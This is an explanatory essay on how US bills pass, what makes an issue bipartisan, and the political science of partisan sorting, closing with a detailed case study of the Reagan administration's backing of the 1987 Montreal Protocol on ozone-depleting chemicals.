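# Technological Risks That Kept Bipartisan Support in the United States, and Whether AI Can

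## What does it mean for a risk to be a bipartisan issue?

In United States politics, an issue is bipartisan when majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, among lawmakers or among voters, support the same course of action. The two parties acted together against the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Climate change also comes from industrial gases, and atmospheric scientists also brought it to public attention, but it became one of the issues that divide the parties most. Artificial intelligence could still become either a bipartisan issue or a partisan one. This matters to people who want federal laws on AI, because almost any federal law needs votes from both parties.

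### How a bill becomes law

The House of Representatives has 435 members, who serve two-year terms and represent districts drawn by population. The Senate has 100, two from each state, who serve six-year terms. Both chambers of Congress must pass identical text before a bill reaches the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) details the steps along the way, which let many people stop a bill but almost nobody force one through.

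A new bill goes first to a committee of members who specialize in its subject. The chair, who always comes from the majority party, picks which bills the committee works on and can usually block a bill that most of the chamber would have passed. Most of the bills the chair doesn't pick go no further and lapse when the two-year Congress ends. If the chair picks a bill, the committee may hold a hearing with outside witnesses and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

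In the House, leaders of the majority party decide what comes to the floor, and a united majority can pass bills without the other party's votes. But the House considers most bills under "suspension of the rules," a faster procedure that limits debate to forty minutes and allows no amendments. Passage then requires two-thirds of those voting. Two-thirds of a full House is 290, so a party with 220 seats needs 70 votes from the other side.

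Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate, so opponents can hold a bill up indefinitely by filibustering. To break a filibuster, sixteen senators sign a motion for cloture, the formal limit on debate, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. Cloture needs three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 senators, so in practice 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. If the motion passes, the Senate can consider the bill for at most thirty more hours before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority.

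Cloture takes floor time even when it succeeds, so the Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent. A leader asks the chamber to take up a bill, and the chamber does so if nobody objects. A senator who warns of an objection has placed a "hold" on the bill, which may send it back to the slower cloture process. A bill that no senator objects to can move very quickly, often with no record of who supported it.

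The bill finally goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely happens, so the president's party has a say even when it controls neither chamber. Different parties have controlled Congress and the presidency for three-quarters of the time since 1980, according to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*.

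Budget reconciliation bills, most nominations, and repeals of recent agency regulations under the Congressional Review Act need only a simple majority in the Senate, not 60 votes. Reconciliation bills deal with spending and taxes and face strict limits on their content. The Republican majority used the Congressional Review Act to repeal regulations several times in 2025, as Roll Call (2025) reported. A party that holds the presidency and a bare majority in both chambers can therefore repeal a new regulation on a technological hazard without the other party's votes, but it usually needs some of those votes to pass a new safety law.

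Most bills will probably need votes from both parties to pass the Senate for some years. Democrats won the chamber in November 2026 and will have 56 seats from January, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, according to Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*. A simple majority could abolish the 60-vote threshold by setting a new precedent, the "nuclear option", and both parties have been tempted to do so. President Donald Trump pressed Senate Republicans to do it for much of 2026, but their leader replied that he lacked the votes. Democrats now disagree among themselves about it. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, thinks the question is unlikely to become pressing before the 2028 election.

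Senators Steve Daines, a Republican, and Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, have proposed a smaller change. They would keep the threshold for ordinary bills but let "bipartisan" bills that have cleared committee pass by simple majority. The press release for the plan, *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”* (Krakoff, 2026), does not define "bipartisan", which is harder to define than it looks.

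### Agreement among whom, and on what

People often call an issue bipartisan without distinguishing the views of voters from those of lawmakers, which can differ widely. For years, large majorities of Democrats and Republicans have told pollsters that they want background checks on private gun sales, yet a 2013 proposal to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Conversely, lawmakers of both parties can settle a technical matter that hardly any voters have thought about.

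Agreement that a problem exists is more common than agreement on what to do about it, but it matters much less. Politicians of both parties have long called the immigration system broken. Some mean that it lets in too many people and others that it leaves millions without legal status, so they have passed little legislation together. The Miller Center counts immigration among Joe Biden's presidential promises that stalled in partisan disagreement. Similarly, if two lawmakers both call a chemical dangerous but one wants a ban and the other a voluntary code, they do not yet have a bipartisan issue under the definition above.

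The party gap is a simple measure of bipartisanship in votes and polls. It is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of Democrats and the share of Republicans who cast the same vote or give the same answer. In a Senate with 50 members from each party, two bills could each get 60 votes but have different party gaps.

| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Total | Party gap |
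|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 | 0 points |
| Bill B | 50 of 50 (100%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 | 80 points |

Both bills have enough votes to overcome a filibuster, and a newspaper might well call both bipartisan, but only Bill A has the support of a majority of each party. Bill B is one party's bill with votes from ten members of the other. If those ten lose their seats or change their minds, any follow-up would lose its support from their party.

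A bill can get a very large vote total even when most of one party opposes it. GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, reported in The Fulcrum on 56 substantive bills that came to a vote in one year, nearly all of them in the House. It graded 33 as "very bipartisan", largely because each had more than 300 votes in favor. That is a reasonable quick test, but in a House of 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, a bill could reach 301 votes with the support of every Republican and just 81 Democrats. Over three-fifths of Democrats would have opposed it, and the gap between the parties would be 62 points.

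Judging whether a bill is bipartisan requires knowing the level of support in each party as well as the gap between them. The gap is also zero when nobody in either party wants the bill, and a bill supported by 95 percent of one party and 60 percent of the other is still bipartisan despite a gap of 35 points.

### Sorting and extremity

Party gaps among voters can widen without anyone's opinions becoming more extreme. Suppose that among a hundred voters, fifty from each party, half want strict rules on a pesticide and half want mild ones. At first the strict camp has 25 Democrats and 25 Republicans. Ten years later it has 45 Democrats and 5 Republicans, so the party gap has grown from zero to 80 percentage points. The public is still evenly split, and the strict camp wants the same rules as before.

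This is partisan sorting, the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. People can adopt their party's position or switch to the party that already shares theirs. Opinions can also grow more extreme without any sorting. If the strict camp came to want a total ban and the mild camp no rules at all, but each camp still drew equally from both parties, the party gap would still be zero.

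Polarization and sorting call for different remedies. When voters have moved to the extremes on an issue but have not sorted by party, a legislator of either party has supporters on both sides and some reason to look for a compromise. Once voters have sorted, nearly all of a legislator's supporters are on one side, and even a mild compromise can look like a concession to the other party. Political scientists have offered several explanations for why voters sort by party on some issues and not others.

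### Most laws pass with votes from both parties

Most laws in the United States still pass with support from both parties, even though the parties are now far apart. *Unified or divided government?* (Curry and Lee, 2020), which summarizes the political scientists' book *The Limits of Party*, reports that roughly 90 percent of laws pass the House with the support of majorities of both parties, and that more than 95 percent get the votes of more than a tenth of the minority party. Even among landmark laws enacted since 2010, 90 percent had the support of most minority-party members in at least one chamber.

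*Non-Party Government*, the journal article that preceded Curry and Lee's book, uses the recorded votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016. For laws in general, it counts each chamber's first passage vote and leaves out votes on the later House–Senate compromise. This is a fairly strict test of their thesis, because the compromise tends to draw wider support. In every Congress since the early 1970s, an average of more than 71 percent of the House minority party still voted for the new laws. For landmark laws, the average was 66 percent. A majority of the House minority party opposed about a third of the landmark laws, so party-line lawmaking does happen, but it is less common than bipartisan lawmaking, and in the House it has not become more common as the parties have grown apart.

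Bipartisan support looks slightly lower in figures that run to 2022. The Miller Center finds that majorities of both parties supported more than 80 percent of laws passed since 2012, and that most of the minority party voted for 64 percent of the important ones. Some of the drop may come from a difference in counting, since Curry and Lee's figure for landmark laws required a minority-party majority in only one chamber. Well-known exceptions to bipartisan lawmaking include the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the tax cuts of 2017. *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026) still describes a polarized Congress that builds consensus and makes policy.

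The parties can pass laws together without liking each other. Curry and Lee followed 265 policy goals that majority parties set themselves between 1985 and 2018, and found only 19 on which the majority pushed a law through against clear opposition from the minority. Much more often, the majority dropped the parts that the minority could not accept, which was how it got 60 percent of its successes when the parties shared control of government. Polarization may even make the final votes more lopsided. With few centrists left to win over one at a time, party leaders bargain with each other, and members follow in blocs. A veteran Republican staffer told Curry and Lee that it was hard to tell what would win "eight Democrats or 30 Democrats".

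A lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence that an issue had some special quality that put it above party. Suppose a law on some technological hazard passed the House by 400 to 20. If majorities of both parties support nine laws in ten, a law picked at random, on farm credit or veterans' hospitals, would probably have that support too. The tally also doesn't show what the bill's sponsors gave up to win those votes.

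Legislators sometimes vote for a bill for reasons that have little to do with the hazard it addresses. In 2019 Congress raised the age for buying tobacco to 21 in a must-pass spending package that also repealed two health-care taxes and funded research on gun violence. That roll call is not evidence of the parties' views on tobacco. Better evidence includes who sponsored a measure, how long it took to pass, what was removed from the text along the way, and whether support survived a change of majority.

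### The selection problem

The 90 percent figure covers only bills that became law. It leaves out bills that died in committee or never got past a filibuster, because they had no passage vote to count. Curry and Lee also looked at what majority parties had tried to do. Of 254 agenda items between 1985 and 2016, the majority got nothing on 124, or 49 percent, and most of what it wanted on only 50. The broad agreement on enacted laws is therefore compatible with a great deal of disagreement over proposals that never pass.

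An explanation of why some hazards kept bipartisan support deserves little confidence until it has been tested on issues that split the parties, such as climate change. Suppose eight hazards kept bipartisan support, and the public trusted the scientists who raised the alarm about each one. Trust would look like the reason. But if the public had also trusted the scientists who warned about eight hazards that became partisan, at least at first, trust would not explain why the two groups differed. Further study of the first eight would not reveal the mistake.

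Eight cases follow: ozone depletion, acid rain, the Year 2000 computer problem, cybersecurity, genetic privacy, opioid addiction, children's online safety and nuclear power. Opioid addiction is included because it grew out of prescription painkillers that companies designed, marketed and sold, and it raised the same question of what a government should require of the makers.

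## Why do some issues stay out of party conflict?

Most political issues never divide the parties. In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) observed that most issues "lie dormant" most of the time, interesting only specialists and the people they directly affect. Political scientists have studied how issues become partisan more than why others don't, but their work suggests what might keep a technological hazard out of party conflict.

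### Shared goals and party reputations

Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, distinguished position issues from valence issues. On position issues, voters want different things, such as higher or lower taxes. On valence issues, nearly everyone wants the same thing and the parties compete over who can deliver it. Corruption was a valence issue in the 1952 presidential election. Republicans accused the Democratic administration of it, and since neither party defended corruption, voters only had to decide whom to blame. Journalists often describe elections as a contest along a line from left to right, where each party picks a position and voters choose the nearer one, but Stokes thought that this picture fit the evidence badly.

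Technological hazards usually start as valence issues, since nobody wants toxic drinking water. But once someone proposes banning the chemical responsible, its manufacturers and the towns that rely on their factories may object, and the ban becomes a position issue. Valence issues can also be bitterly partisan, as corruption was in 1952. Stokes's distinction helps explain why both parties would call a hazard a problem, but not why they would agree on a remedy.

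Voters also trust one party more than the other to handle certain issues, which political scientists call issue ownership. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, argued that candidates emphasize the issues their party owns, hoping voters will base their choice on them. According to *Issue Ownership and Representation*, for example, Democrats own the environment and Republicans own defense. A party gains when the public thinks about an issue it owns, so the other party would rather change the subject than help pass a law that draws attention to that issue. *Issue Ownership and Representation* also finds that politicians use the public's trust to enact policies that don't respond to changes in public opinion, which could make their proposals harder for the other party to accept.

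Ownership of an issue can change. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik and colleagues, 2003) found that neither party automatically owns issues such as the economy or the conduct of officials, for which voters credit or blame parties depending on events. Green and Jennings also describe parties gaining and losing ownership, drawing on decades of polls from five countries. Neither party owns a new hazard at first, unless voters treat it as part of a subject that one party already owns, such as the environment.

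### Leaders usually divide before voters do

Racial desegregation is the classic case of an issue on which the parties switched positions. Carmines and Stimson scored members of Congress on their desegregation votes from 1945 to 1980 and compared the party averages. In 1945 the Republicans, still the "party of Lincoln", were the more liberal party on race, because southerners dominated the Democrats. The gap began to close after the 1958 elections. By 1980 the Democrats were the more liberal party in every region.

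Voters were slow to notice that the parties differed on race. In 1960, a national survey asked which party was more likely to make sure that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. About 23 percent said the Democrats, 21 percent said the Republicans and 56 percent saw no difference. Voters began to tell the parties apart only shortly before the 1964 election. After that, racial liberals came to like the Democrats better than racial conservatives did, and eventually people's party loyalties lined up with their views on race.

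If other issues follow this sequence, a poll showing no party gap is weak evidence that none will develop, and votes in Congress give an earlier warning. Carmines and Stimson thought the sequence was general, but they chose race because that was where they were most likely to find it. Adams argues in *Abortion* that abortion followed the same pattern. Both issues stir strong emotions and ended in division, so they don't show how often leaders disagree about an issue that voters never take up. Carmines and Stimson expected many new links between issues and parties to fade quickly.

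Geoffrey Layman and Thomas Carsey found in 2002 that Democrats and Republicans had moved apart on social welfare, race and cultural issues such as abortion at the same time since the 1970s. They called this conflict extension. Many theorists had expected a new conflict between the parties to displace an old one. Conflict extension was probably easier because voters who disagreed about civil rights already tended to disagree about guns and abortion before the parties took clear sides on those subjects. A technological hazard may be drawn into party conflict in the same way if the proposed response resembles one side of an older dispute. For instance, a proposed ban on a chemical can look like part of the dispute over how far the government should regulate business.

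Party leaders matter because many voters take their opinions from them. John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* argues that people who follow politics hear more political messages and tend to reject those that clash with their existing loyalties. When leaders of both parties send the same message, attentive people in both parties move toward it. When the leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart, while people who ignore politics hardly change. *Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* examined several decades of opinions on abortion, race and social welfare. Consistent with Zaller's account, it found that only well-informed citizens responded as the parties' leaders grew more distinct.

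People may choose a party because they agree with its positions, or adopt those positions after choosing the party. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to find out which came first. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes, and Al Gore opposed it. Voters who learned where the candidates stood mostly adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred, and few switched candidates. Lenz did find that voters judged politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy, which is close to Stokes's idea of a valence issue.

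Leaders have limited influence over public opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later concluded that his earlier book had understated how much opinions that leaders cannot easily shape matter. In a survey that followed the same Americans from 1973 to 1997, partisanship shaped opinions on issues until 1982, but opinions shaped partisanship after that. Party cues, the signals supporters use to learn their party's position, probably matter most on new and technical subjects, where few voters already have an opinion.

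### Competition for credit

Parties can also fight over a proposal that neither objects to in principle. In *Beyond Ideology*, published before her research with James Curry, Frances Lee argues that many Senate disputes come from competition for power, even on matters where liberals and conservatives generally agree. The president is the most visible member of a party, so a presidential success tends to help that party's members in Congress. The other party's members gain little from it and may lose support. A president who endorses a bill therefore gives them a reason to oppose it.

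Lee tested this on about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, and Ezra Klein described the results in his New Yorker article *The Unpersuaded*. Nearly 4,000 of the votes were on matters that should have drawn support from both parties, such as a mission to Mars. About a third of these votes split along party lines when the president was not involved, but more than half did when the president took a stand. Presidential involvement also widened the divide on issues that were already partisan, such as taxes.

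Presidents may simply take stands on the more controversial bills. Lee tried to rule this out in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) by comparing votes on similar subjects, and found that the parties were still farther apart on items from the president's agenda. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't eliminate it, because one bill can be much more controversial than another on the same subject.

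Baker (2016), in *Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support*, compared members of opposite parties who had otherwise identical voting records. Across more than 6,000 votes from 1971 to 2010, members of the opposition were about 6 percent less likely to support the president's position on priorities from the latest State of the Union speech. The difference was larger for issues that took up more of the speech, but only under divided government, when the opposition controlled at least one chamber. Baker suggests this may be because an opposition-led chamber votes on more bills that the president opposes. If so, control over which bills come to a vote matters more than how much of the speech an issue takes up.

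Presidents can also unite the parties by provoking both. A Social Science Research Council essay notes that Democrats and Republicans in Congress often work together to challenge the president on foreign policy.

Congress passed a law in 2025 on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against the dollar, while the parties were still forming positions on the technology. President Trump urged Congress to pass it, and his family had a stake in a company that issued a stablecoin. The House passed it 308 to 122, with the support of nearly all Republicans and 102 of 212 Democrats. Lee's argument would predict this split, but the vote is weak evidence for the argument. Some Democrats objected to the Trump family's profits and others thought the bill protected consumers too little, so it is hard to tell how they would have voted on the same text under another president.

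Congress voted along party lines more often in 2025 than in any other year that CQ Roll Call has studied. Lesniewski and Kelly report in *Vote studies* that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3 percent of roll calls, up from the previous record of 74.6 percent in 2023. Most laws can still have support from both parties, as Curry and Lee found, because most roll calls are on amendments, procedure or nominations and do not enact a law. Party-line voting can also become more common without any single issue becoming more partisan, if Congress votes more often on issues that already divide the parties. Lee's *Agreeing to disagree* (2008) found that the kinds of issues that had always divided the parties most took up a growing share of the Senate's votes from 1981 to 2004.

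### Policy made out of public view

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe how small groups of specialists make much of American policy. A typical group includes a few members of Congress, officials from one agency, and the industry they regulate. It can work undisturbed for decades if outsiders have a favorable impression of the subject or none at all.

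Pesticides are one example. After the Second World War, most people thought of pesticides as a way to grow more food and left them to the farm committees in Congress, the Department of Agriculture and the manufacturers. In the 1960s, Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* and a series of scares drew attention to the harm that pesticides did to wildlife and possibly to people. Critics took their case to the courts and to other committees, where the manufacturers had fewer allies. In 1970, President Richard Nixon moved pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture to the new Environmental Protection Agency.

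Public attention broke up the old arrangement without making the environment a partisan issue at the time. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act 73 to 0 in 1970. Baumgartner and Jones explain why attention leads to rapid change after years of stability, but that change can be partisan or bipartisan.

In 2021, the newsletter Slow Boring made the stronger claim that the parties cooperate on obscure bills because the public isn't watching, an idea it called "Secret Congress." The argument builds on Lee's. Few voters will see an obscure bill as a win for the president, so members of the other party can support it without attracting a primary challenger. The newsletter's examples include an overhaul of veterans' services, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics, and an energy law that cut the use of a potent greenhouse gas but wasn't known as a climate bill.

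*The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, in Brown Political Review, objects that the media may ignore these bills because nobody is fighting about them. It points out that a proposal to ban stock trading by members of Congress has drawn both bipartisan support and a lot of coverage. It also cites the 2021 infrastructure law, a weaker example because only 19 of the 50 Republican senators voted for it, so it did not have majority support among Republicans. One of Slow Boring's own examples, a 2021 technology bill that got 68 votes in the Senate, has the same problem, since only 19 of those votes were Republican.

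An issue can be well known even if the bargaining over it stays private. Lee (2019) gave a House committee a "cautionary note" about making Congress more transparent. Negotiators can try out a concession more easily if they can win something in return before their supporters hear about it.

### The seven conditions

This research suggests seven conditions that might help a hazard keep bipartisan support. Three follow directly from the theories of issue ownership, party cues and competition for credit: no party owns the issue, someone in the more skeptical party sponsors the response, and voters and the media pay little attention to the issue (low salience).

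A president can be the sponsor, despite Lee's findings. An endorsement is riskiest when the president's party already favors action, because the skeptical party would give its opponents a victory by agreeing. If the president leads the skeptical party, the endorsement reaches the members who most need persuading, and the other party could deny the president credit only by voting against something it wants.

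Bipartisan support should also be easier to keep when the hazard harms both parties' voters. David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) argued that members of Congress want achievements they can take credit for at the next election. Members of both parties can tell their constituents they acted on a hazard that hurts people in Republican and Democratic districts alike, but if it hurts only one party's voters, members of the other party may see only the bill's cost.

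Both parties must also accept the remedy. Curry and Lee found that majority parties often succeed by dropping what the minority cannot accept. The remedy can also affect whether people believe in the problem. In 2014 experiments by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, Republicans were more likely to accept scientists' statements about climate change after reading about a free-market response than after reading about regulation.

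Companies have more to lose from a safety rule than most voters have to gain. James Q. Wilson pointed out in 1980 that when a few firms bear the costs of a rule and the whole public shares the benefits, the firms have much more reason to organize. Firms are less effective at opposing a rule when they disagree among themselves, and some may even want it. Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked having no legal competition for a day. A company that sells a safe substitute for a dangerous product can benefit in a similar way when a rule restricts that product.

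Zaller's book is the main source for the last condition, that people in both parties trust the experts. Zaller imagines a country whose citizens have different values, and each citizen relies on experts who share theirs. If the experts still agree, citizens on every side hear the same advice from someone they trust. Zaller has since written that this parable has major problems. In practice, most people hear about expert opinion from politicians and the media, who can ignore it or choose experts they like.

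| Condition | Why it might help | Main source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No party owner | Neither party gains just because the issue is in the news | Petrocik | Both parties keep supporting action after voters come to trust one of them much more on the issue |
| Harm to both parties' voters | Members of both parties can take credit for acting | Mayhew | The parties split over a hazard that hurts their voters equally |
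| An acceptable remedy | Nobody has to give up a principle to vote for it | Curry and Lee | The skeptical party still opposes a bill after its sponsors remove the parts it disliked |
| A divided or willing industry | Opponents have less money and organization | Wilson, Yandle | Both parties pass a law that the whole industry fought |
| A sponsor in the skeptical party | Its voters get a cue to support the bill, and it shares the credit | Zaller, Lenz, Lee | A prominent sponsor's own party votes no anyway |
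| Low salience | Few voters see the bill as a win for the other side | Slow Boring, Lee | Famous hazards keep bipartisan support as often as obscure ones |
| Trusted experts | Both parties' voters hear the same advice from people they believe | Zaller | The parties split while voters in both still trust the experts |

Each of these conditions only makes agreement more likely, so one exception would not refute any of them. A condition can explain why the parties agreed or split only if it was present before they took positions. Otherwise, a result of bipartisanship can easily be mistaken for its cause. Once the parties have split over a hazard, one of them will probably become identified with the issue, the media will cover the fight, and some voters will stop trusting the experts.

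### When low salience prevents action

Low salience may protect agreement, but it also removes the pressure to act. Committee chairs have little reason to take up a bill that no voter has asked for. A company that would lose from a safety law may be content for the hazard to go unnoticed.

The microbead ban avoided this problem because the pressure came from the states. Companies added tiny plastic beads to face scrubs and toothpaste, and many of the beads passed through sewage plants into lakes and rivers. Illinois banned them in 2014 and California in 2015, with different rules. Several large manufacturers had already promised to stop using the beads, and the industry preferred one national law to separate state laws. In December 2015 Congress passed a ban without a recorded vote in either chamber. The ban preempted, or overrode, the states' own rules.

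Court rulings and fixed deadlines could also push Congress to act on a hazard that few voters have heard of. Without such pressure, low public attention may only lead the parties to agree to do nothing. If low attention protects bipartisan support, hazards that became famous before Congress acted should have split the parties more often than obscure ones. Obscure hazards should also have waited longer for a law if a lack of pressure delays action.

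## Why did the Reagan administration back the ozone treaty?

In September 1987 the United States and about two dozen other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ronald Reagan, a Republican president who favored less regulation, set the American negotiating position himself, overruling several of his appointees. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 the following March.

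The treaty therefore had a sponsor in the more skeptical party, which is one of the seven conditions. But Reagan was an unlikely sponsor, because his administration had at first shown little interest in extending the limits on these chemicals.

### From spray cans to the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam insulation because they are cheap, nontoxic and react with almost nothing. Because they are so unreactive, they last for decades in the air, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom. It can repeat this cycle many thousands of times, destroying an ozone molecule each time. The ozone layer absorbs much of the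 sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed this theory in 1974. Consumers reacted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. Congress added an ozone section to the Clean Air Act in 1977, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978.

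Concern then faded. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from well over 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its signatories to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that a huge hole opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Existing models had predicted a slow decline. Nobody yet knew whether chlorine had caused the hole, but the discovery put CFCs back in the news.

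### The fight inside the administration

By 1987 the administration had to decide whether to regulate CFCs further. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to propose a decision by December 1. Cabinet papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) warned that the Clean Air Act set a low threshold for action. If the EPA had to act alone, American companies would face new limits while foreign competitors kept selling CFCs, so even an official who disliked regulation might prefer a treaty.

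In November 1986 the State Department had approved the goal of a freeze on emissions, followed by cuts of as much as 95 percent. Richard Benedick, a career diplomat, led the negotiations, with strong support from Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records with commentary, describes how officials from the Interior and Commerce departments, the White House budget office and the White House science office reopened basic questions about the science and the cost in early 1987. By spring the proposed treaty had shrunk to a freeze, a cut of 20 percent and a further cut of 30 percent, which the skeptics particularly disliked.

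Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, became their best-known member. In late May newspapers reported that he had suggested a campaign urging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. He had reportedly raised the idea at a meeting of the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee in charge of the issue. Environmentalists called it the "Ray-Ban Plan", and an NRDC lawyer pointed out that crops and wildlife could not wear sunglasses.

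Accounts of what Hodel proposed differ. TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* reported that he had advised against signing any agreement. The Los Angeles Times's *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported his spokesman's claim that Hodel only wanted the president to see several options, though the spokesman did not deny that Hodel had stressed protection from the sun. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* doubts that the proposal ever existed. The options memo that the Domestic Policy Council sent Reagan in June does not include a sun-protection campaign, and it lists the Interior Department among the supporters of a freeze. By then, Hodel's department was asking for a weaker treaty rather than no treaty.

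Secretary of State George Shultz worried that the skeptics would undo a nearly finished negotiation. On June 1 he wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the council, asking him to take the dispute to Reagan without delay. Meese answered the next day that other cabinet members should have their say first. Benedick and Thomas needed an ally of Shultz's rank because Benedick was too junior to overrule a cabinet secretary and Thomas had only recently joined the council.

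### Lives and dollars

The president's own economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, whose support the skeptics might have expected, changed their position on regulation after comparing the costs and benefits. In its talking points for a June meeting with Reagan, *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the council admitted that it had doubted the case for regulation and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf.

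Council member Thomas Moore summarized the comparison in a May memo, *Ozone Background Paper* (1987). Moore used the EPA's estimate that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. These steps would cost at most $13 billion, and Moore put the benefits at about 100 times the cost, which implies roughly $1.3 trillion. The further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, a benefit of $106 billion. Both benefit figures work out to about $1.3 million per death prevented.

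Such estimates were very uncertain. A few months earlier, the EPA's preliminary figure was 800,000 deaths by 2075 if emissions kept growing, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. Moore also assumed that people would not change their behavior, and the calculations did not account for better cancer treatment. But Moore left out cataracts, nonfatal cancers and damage to crops. Even if the first steps prevented only a tenth as many deaths, their benefits would still be 10 times their costs, rather than 100 times.

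The economists also answered the sunglasses argument by pointing out that people value being able to go outside without covering up, so having to avoid the sun is a loss to them, even if it never appears in a government budget.

The result did depend on an ethical judgment. Most of the people the treaty would save had not been born, and economists normally give less weight to benefits that arrive far in the future. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, recalls that officials adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. Any reasonable comparison then favored regulation overwhelmingly.

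### Reagan's decision

Reagan met the council on June 18. "Right now I don't have the answers," he wrote in his diary. By June 24 he had initialed a choice on every question in the options memo.

| Question | What the agencies wanted | Reagan's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) at 1986 levels? | Unanimous support | Yes |
| Cut CFCs by 20 percent about four years after the treaty takes effect? | Automatic cut: EPA, State and most others. Only after a majority vote of the treaty's members: Interior. No scheduled cut: the White House science office | Automatic cut |
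| Cut CFCs by a further 30 percent about four years later? | Automatic cut: EPA and State. Only after a majority vote: Justice, Defense, Energy and three others. No scheduled cut: Interior, Commerce and the science office | Automatic cut |
| Ask for credit for the 1978 aerosol ban? | Yes: Interior, the science office and the Council on Environmental Quality. No: State, EPA and four others | No |

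"Automatic" meant that a cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. On the further 30 percent cut, Reagan sided with two agencies against nine. The National Security Archive slightly overstates this when it says he denied every option the Interior Department supported. Interior also favored the freeze and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty, and Reagan approved both. The whole council wanted some agreement, but its members disagreed about how much the treaty should commit to in advance.

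It is still unclear why Reagan chose the strongest version. Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions and thought a letter from Shultz's deputy on the evening of June 18 had also helped. Thomas told TIME that Reagan was supportive on environmental issues, especially once it was clear that businesses supported action and alternatives had a market. In a documentary, Shultz pointed to Reagan's love of the outdoors and his skin cancer operation. NRDC, in *Week 142 President Trump Honors Science Denial Again*, credits its own lawsuit. The National Security Archive adds that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened the administration's conservatives that summer.

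Most of these people credit the factor they were closest to, and several may be right. But the lawsuit and the economics explain the treaty better than they explain the automatic second cut. A weaker agreement would also have bound foreign companies, and Moore had noted that the benefits of the second cut exceeded its costs by a much smaller ratio. Shultz's influence and pressure from Congress better explain the second cut. The Senate had already passed a resolution asking for an automatic 50 percent cut, the same total as the two steps.

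### Did DuPont lead or follow?

DuPont, a chemical company with more than half of the country's CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, had resisted limits for a decade. In the 1970s it warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs, but it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. In September 1986 it endorsed a worldwide limit on production.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change largely to the state of DuPont's business. American producers had lost an estimated fifth of world sales when their aerosol market collapsed, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans. American factories could make more CFCs than they could sell, and for over ten years CFC prices rose no faster than inflation.

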